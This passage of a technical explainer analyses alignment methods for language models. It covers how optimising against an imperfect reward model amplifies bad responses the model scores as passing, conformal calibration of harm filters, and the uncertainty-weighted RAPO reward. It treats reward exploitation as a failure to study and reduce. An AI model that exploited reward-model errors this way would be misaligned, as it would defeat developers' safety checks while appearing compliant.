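Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad and the reward model scores them as failing. Another 2% are bad, but the reward model scores them as passing. The remaining 78% are good and pass.

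With r₀ = 0, raising the scored pass rate from 80% to 95% multiplies the probability of every passing response by 1.19, including the undetected bad ones, whose share grows from 2% to 2.4%. Another 5% of responses still fail, so 7.4% are bad in total. This is well below the original 22% but above the 5% that the developer wanted to allow.

Requiring a scored pass rate of 97.4% would reduce the true share of bad responses to 5%. Even a pass rate of 100% would leave 2.5%, since one in 40 passing responses is bad. Scoring more responses with the same reward model reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the model's scoring errors. The held-out test in HC-RLHF has the same weakness.

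A main reward that favours the undetected bad responses can make them much more common. If they score 1 higher on r₀ than the other passing responses and β = 0.5, their odds relative to those responses rise by a factor of 7.4. At a scored pass rate of 95%, they then make up about 15% of all responses. The total share of bad responses is about 20%, hardly lower than before training, even though the constraint holds exactly.

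### Calibrating machine scores against human ratings

Conformal tail risk control, the method of Chen and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and decides which of its responses to accept. It needs a sample of prompts and a machine score for harm:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and people rate how harmful each one is.
2. For every possible cut-off on the machine score, the developer keeps the responses below it and records the worst human rating among them. This rating can only stay the same or rise as the cut-off becomes looser.
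3. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the chosen risk measure of these worst ratings, and picks the loosest cut-off at which the bound, there and at every stricter cut-off, stays within the limit.

In use, the model may return any candidate below the cut-off. If there are none, it declines to answer, and the method counts that refusal as harmless.

The risk measure can be a quantile, CVaR or another weighted average of quantiles. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the risk according to human ratings is within the limit. This guarantee holds even if the machine scores are inaccurate, but the cut-off then becomes stricter, and the model has to discard more responses or decline more often.

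The introduction states this guarantee for finite samples, but the paper's preferred version is valid only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. Two more conservative versions do hold for finite samples. One of them uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound a quantile with a higher quantile of the sample. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the shift is 1.75 percentage points, so the 91.75th percentile of the sample bounds the 90th percentile. Bounding the 99th percentile this way takes about 18,400 prompts, because with 6,000 the shift would go past the highest rating in the sample.

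Recording the worst rating in each set also makes the method cautious. In the earlier example, 2.5% of passing responses are bad. With 32 independent responses per prompt, about 26 pass, and there is a 48% chance that at least one of them is bad. A developer who needs only one response per prompt could calibrate with one candidate each, but the method would then refuse more often. Calibration cannot separate bad responses from good ones when a pass/fail score gives both the same mark, so if the developer allowed only 1% of responses to be bad, the method would reject everything.

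Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B's responses to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and retrained versions of it on biased data to produce the machine scores. The rank correlation between the original classifier's scores and the machine scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

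All three versions of the method kept the risk within the limit, apart from sampling error. The preferred version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest attempts per accepted response. Closer agreement between the two scores reduced the number of attempts further. Human ratings would be expensive, since 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 responses each could require rating 192,000 responses.

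The guarantee covers new prompts only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, as the paper states. Suppose the chosen cut-off lets through bad responses to 2% of ordinary prompts and 20% of adversarial ones. If 5% of the calibration prompts are adversarial, the overall rate is 2.9%. If half the prompts in deployment are adversarial, the rate rises to 11%. The paper suggests reweighting the calibration data to match the new prompts, but this requires knowing how the distribution has changed.

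Further fine-tuning changes the model's responses, so the filter has to be calibrated after training. Training under a percentile constraint complements the calibrated filter, since it should leave fewer responses for the filter to reject.

### Building uncertainty into the reward

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, try to estimate where the reward model is unreliable and account for this during training. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores, which ran from 1 to 20. For the better response in each test pair, the ten scores typically had a standard deviation of about 2. The difference between the two responses' scores varied much less across models. On reasoning questions, the average variance of this difference was 0.09, compared with 4.71 for the score itself.

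Two reward models can rank responses almost identically but put different responses above the same absolute threshold.

Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that noise in the reward leads training to produce a model with a lower true average reward than the reference model. Their method, RAPO, replaces the reward R with

(R − c)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the reward models' scores for that response, and c is an average of the scores for the prompt, with more weight on the more certain ones. A response that is 2 above c with a variance of 4 gets 0.5. One that is only 1 above c, but with a variance of 0.25, gets 4. Training therefore favours modest improvements that the reward models agree on.

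The theorem behind this assumes that the reward noise is Gaussian with a known covariance, and that the update is too small to reduce any response's probability to zero. Under these conditions, an update that uses the noise covariance to measure distance from the reference model has the lowest risk of any update with a similar quadratic distance limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this risk is below any particular value, because the risk depends on the unknown true rewards. The theorem also doesn't cover RAPO, which uses the usual KL limit because the exact update is impractical for whole texts.

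An evaluation of RAPO used 20 small reward models and treated a separate reward model, based on human preferences, as the "true" reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability that ordinary PPO made the model worse than the reference was 28% under the tightest limit on the update and 64% under the loosest. With RAPO, it was between 5% and 7%. For Pythia-1.4B, RAPO reduced the probability from 38% to 25% under the loosest limit and made no clear difference under tight limits. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance, a more obvious remedy, made little difference for either model.

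These figures do not measure how much the successful models improved, so a method that reliably produced small improvements would look very good. The risk also concerns the average reward, so a model could count as improved even if its worst responses got worse.

A developer could still use several reward models in a percentile constraint by counting a response as passing only if nearly all of them score it above the threshold. Suppose this rule catches three quarters of the undetected bad responses in the earlier example but also rejects 8% of the good responses. The share of passing responses that are bad then falls from 2.5% to 0.7%. Removing every failing response would require a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.32 nats instead of 0.22, because fewer of the reference model's responses pass.

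The rule cannot catch errors that all the reward models share, and such errors are likely when the models learn from the same data. RAPO can even amplify them, because when every reward model gives a bad response the same high score, the variance is small and the response gets a large weight.

The reward models are more likely to share an undetected error on new kinds of prompts, because the training data may contain nothing that would reveal it. The theorem also defines risk as an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so a model with lower average risk than the reference model may still do worse on the prompts it receives in deployment. Disagreement between the reward models might give some warning, but only if the developer keeps using them to score responses after training.
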